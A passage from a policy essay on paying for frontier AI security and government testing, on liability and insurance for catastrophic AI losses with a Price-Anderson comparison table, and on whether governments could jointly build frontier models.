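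The obvious objection is that these companies are rich. At 4% interest, Anthropic's $132 billion in cash and short-term investments would earn enough in less than a month to pay for RAND's most expensive facility.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, raises the more political objection that talk of an arms race with China wins AI companies government support and shields them from regulation by making their success a matter of national security. It also notes that OpenAI lobbied for government help while accepting only a few conditions, including compliance with security measures. By its account, the Trump administration then increased support for the industry and dropped conditions the Biden administration had set out. A later government could likewise keep paying a security subsidy but drop the conditions attached to it.

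IFP's 2025 proposal relied mainly on incentives other than cash. It suggested "Special Compute Zones", where the government would speed up permits and help finance power plants for clusters of at least five gigawatts if developers met security requirements. This would give developers a commercial reason to pay for security, but people living near the sites would have less say over what gets built. Most Americans already oppose having an AI data centre in their area, according to a Gallup poll that IFP cites.

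The case for public help is strongest where companies can't buy what they need. Intelligence agencies know which groups are trying to break in and how, and they can screen staff and stage test attacks as skilled as a foreign state's. Research into tamper-resistant chips also benefits every developer, so each has a reason to let another pay for it. IFP wants the government to build a secure cluster that officials could use for sensitive work and the public would still own whatever happened to the companies. The leading developers should pay for ordinary security at their own sites.

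### Paying for tests

CAISI, the government's testing centre, needs far less money than the companies whose models it tests. IFP recommends a budget of at least $84 million a year and a staff of 184. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, suggested $50 to $100 million.

That $84 million is about 3% of a $3 billion final training run and 0.4% of a $20 billion development cost. It is also less than the roughly $110 million that the developer in the earlier example loses from a day's delay. If more staff let CAISI finish a single review one week sooner, the developer would gain $770 million, enough to fund the centre for nine years. Developers who complain about slow reviews therefore have good reason to want a well-funded reviewer.

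AI companies could pay for testing through fees, as drug companies partly do at the FDA. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers nearly all its budget from the companies it regulates. Fees make the companies that create the need for testing pay for it, and they protect the tester from sudden cuts by politicians. Frazier and Rozenshtein report that CISA, the federal agency that helps defend infrastructure from hackers, lost about a third of its workforce to budget cuts, and that the administration then planned to hire for more than 300 posts.

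An agency funded by developers may come to treat them as customers. The risk is greater if a company pays for each test and can threaten to submit fewer models, or can choose among competing private testers. A compulsory yearly charge based on revenue avoids most of that pressure, because the developer owes the same amount whether its model passes or fails. At Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, a 0.1% charge would raise about $68 million a year from that company alone. Congress could set the charge in law and keep the companies out of decisions about the agency's budget.

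Fees can't cover everything CAISI should do. CAISI would struggle to collect a fee from Moonshot for testing Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. An American start-up might also avoid publishing a useful model if it had to pay for a long biological trial. Taxpayers should fund this work, since it protects the public from models that the fee-paying companies didn't make.

### Losses that a company can't pay

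Limited liability means that a company's owners can lose only what they invested. This makes it much easier to raise money, but it also means that very large losses fall on other people. A company that expects this has less reason to prevent those losses.

Suppose a precaution costs $500 million and lowers the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. It prevents $1 billion of expected harm, so the developer ought to take it. But if the developer and its owners have only $50 billion to lose, the precaution saves them $50 million on average, so they do better to skip it. Economists call such a company "judgment-proof", because a court can order it to pay but can't collect the full amount.

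Even a company worth more than a trillion dollars might be unable to compensate the victims of a disaster, because its market value depends on future profits that the disaster could wipe out. Anthropic's cash would cover only about 13% of a $1 trillion loss. If it went bankrupt, victims would also have to compete for that cash with suppliers whose contracts run to hundreds of billions of dollars. The high valuation still gives its shareholders a reason to be cautious, provided they expect a court or the public to blame the company.

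Who pays for catastrophic losses depends partly on the standard of liability. Under negligence, victims have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the developer has to pay for harm its product causes even if the developer was careful. Courts then don't have to decide how careful an AI developer should be, which is difficult while nobody agrees on the right safeguards. Strict liability also gives developers a reason to look for precautions that no regulator has thought of.

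Misuse complicates this, because a legislature would have to say explicitly that the developer must pay for an attacker's crime, and decide how much. If the attacker could have done the same with a free model, charging the developer for the full loss would be unfair and would deter useful products. A court could instead charge the developer only for the uplift its model gave the attacker, but uplift would be even harder to measure after an attack than in a laboratory.

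Payment after a catastrophe may also come too late to change anyone's behaviour. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed letting courts award extra damages after smaller accidents that could easily have become disasters. A developer would then pay for part of the larger risk while it was still solvent. But juries would have to guess how close the accident came to disaster, and some dangerous models might never cause a small accident first.

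### Insurance and the nuclear precedent

A law could require every large developer to carry insurance. Money to cover losses would then be in place before a disaster, and the insurer would have a reason to inspect the developer and charge more for poor safeguards. But insurers set prices from past losses, and there has been no catastrophe of this kind. Insurers also avoid risks that could bankrupt them. Since 2023, Lloyd's of London has required its insurers to exclude the most severe state-backed attacks from standalone cyber policies. Such an attack is one of the main disasters that AI insurance would have to cover.

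Nuclear power had the same difficulty in the 1950s. Insurers would cover only a small part of the damage from a serious reactor accident, and companies were unwilling to build reactors without a limit on their liability. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Under the current version, the owner of a large reactor buys about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, in yearly instalments. With about 95 reactors, the two layers come to roughly $16 billion. The companies owe nothing beyond that, although Congress has promised to consider further compensation. In a serious accident, the companies also give up most of their legal defences, so victims don't have to prove negligence.

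The table below shows how different rules would divide a $1 trillion loss. It assumes that the responsible developer could raise $50 billion after the disaster and that compulsory insurance would cover $10 billion. In the last row, five developers each owe up to $20 billion.

| Rule | Responsible developer | Insurers | Other companies | Victims and taxpayers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence, if the developer was careful | $0 | $0 | $0 | $1,000 billion |
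| Strict liability | $50 billion | $0 | $0 | $950 billion |
| Strict liability and compulsory insurance | $50 billion | $10 billion | $0 | $940 billion |
| Price-Anderson at its nuclear size | $0.2 billion | $0.5 billion | $15.6 billion | $984 billion |
| Price-Anderson enlarged for AI | $20 billion | $10 billion | $80 billion | $890 billion |

Even the enlarged scheme would cover only 11% of the loss. Victims would get more than under strict liability, but the responsible developer would pay less than half as much, so it would have less reason to be careful. But each developer would owe $20 billion if a rival caused a disaster, so each would want to know how its rivals protected their models. That could support the shared safety standards that OpenAI and Anthropic say they want. A pool of American companies would leave out Chinese developers, and it would work badly for open-weight models,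 whose developers can't see who uses them.

Congress capped the nuclear industry's liability in 1957 because it wanted reactors and investors wouldn't fund them without a cap. AI developers are already investing hundreds of billions of dollars a year without one. Copying the cap for AI would therefore give developers something valuable for very little in return, unless Congress imposed strict security and testing duties in exchange.

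If taxpayers will cover the remaining $890 billion anyway, the government could charge developers for that protection in advance. At a 0.1% chance of disaster a year, a fair premium for the whole industry would be $890 million a year, and developers with better safeguards could pay less. But the probability is again uncertain. In the survey of epidemic risk described earlier, the middle half of forecasters gave estimates from 0.005% to 1%, which would put the premium between about $45 million and $8.9 billion. A government could start with a low charge and raise it for developers that failed tests, which would at least give them a reason to improve.

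### Could governments build frontier models themselves?

A publicly owned developer has no shareholders demanding an early release, and the government behind it already bears much of the loss from a catastrophe. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) propose in a memo, *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, that countries other than the United States and China build frontier models together. Their main aim is independence, and they warn that countries relying on foreign models could lose access at any time. Seven months later, the US government's order led Anthropic to cut off Fable 5 everywhere, which supports their warning.

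They also expect that the partnership would give companies in member countries cheap, guaranteed access to the models and give governments more influence over international rules. It could recruit widely, since 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. But that count includes people who left for American companies years ago, many of whom may not want to return.

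The blueprint projects that the leading training run will cost $1.1 billion in 2026 and $6.6 billion in 2028, when the leading cluster would cost $20.6 billion. For comparison, Abecassis and colleagues count more than €20 billion in existing European Union commitments, including five large sites with at least 100,000 AI chips each.

That would not be enough to stay at the frontier. If final runs take 10 to 23% of research computing, as Denain and Wu found, a programme making one $6.6 billion run a year would need $29 to $66 billion a year for research computing alone. The cluster estimate also looks low, because $20.6 billion buys only about half a gigawatt at Epoch AI's price. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that keeping up would probably require significantly more investment.

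They reply that members needn't match American spending, and point to DeepSeek and Mistral, a French developer, which came close to the frontier for less. But those companies were following the leaders, a strategy the blueprint rejects because the leaders may restrict access or pull further ahead. Members could probably afford a model that is several months behind, but it is much less clear that they could afford one that keeps up with the leaders.

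A new programme would also add another competitor to the race. In the simplest version of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, where nobody knows anyone's capability, going from five teams to six lowers every team's safety level by a sixth. The effect disappears if enmity also falls by a sixth, which is possible if the new team shares its safety research and cares less about winning. But governments that create a programme because they fear dependence have their own reason to hurry. The programme would also give thieves another set of weights to steal, perhaps from sites in several countries with different security standards.

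The partnership could avoid much of this danger by working on reliability and security without trying to match the leaders' most dangerous abilities. Abecassis and colleagues already list trustworthiness among the areas where members could do well. But members would still need American or Chinese companies for the strongest models, and those companies or their governments could cut them off.
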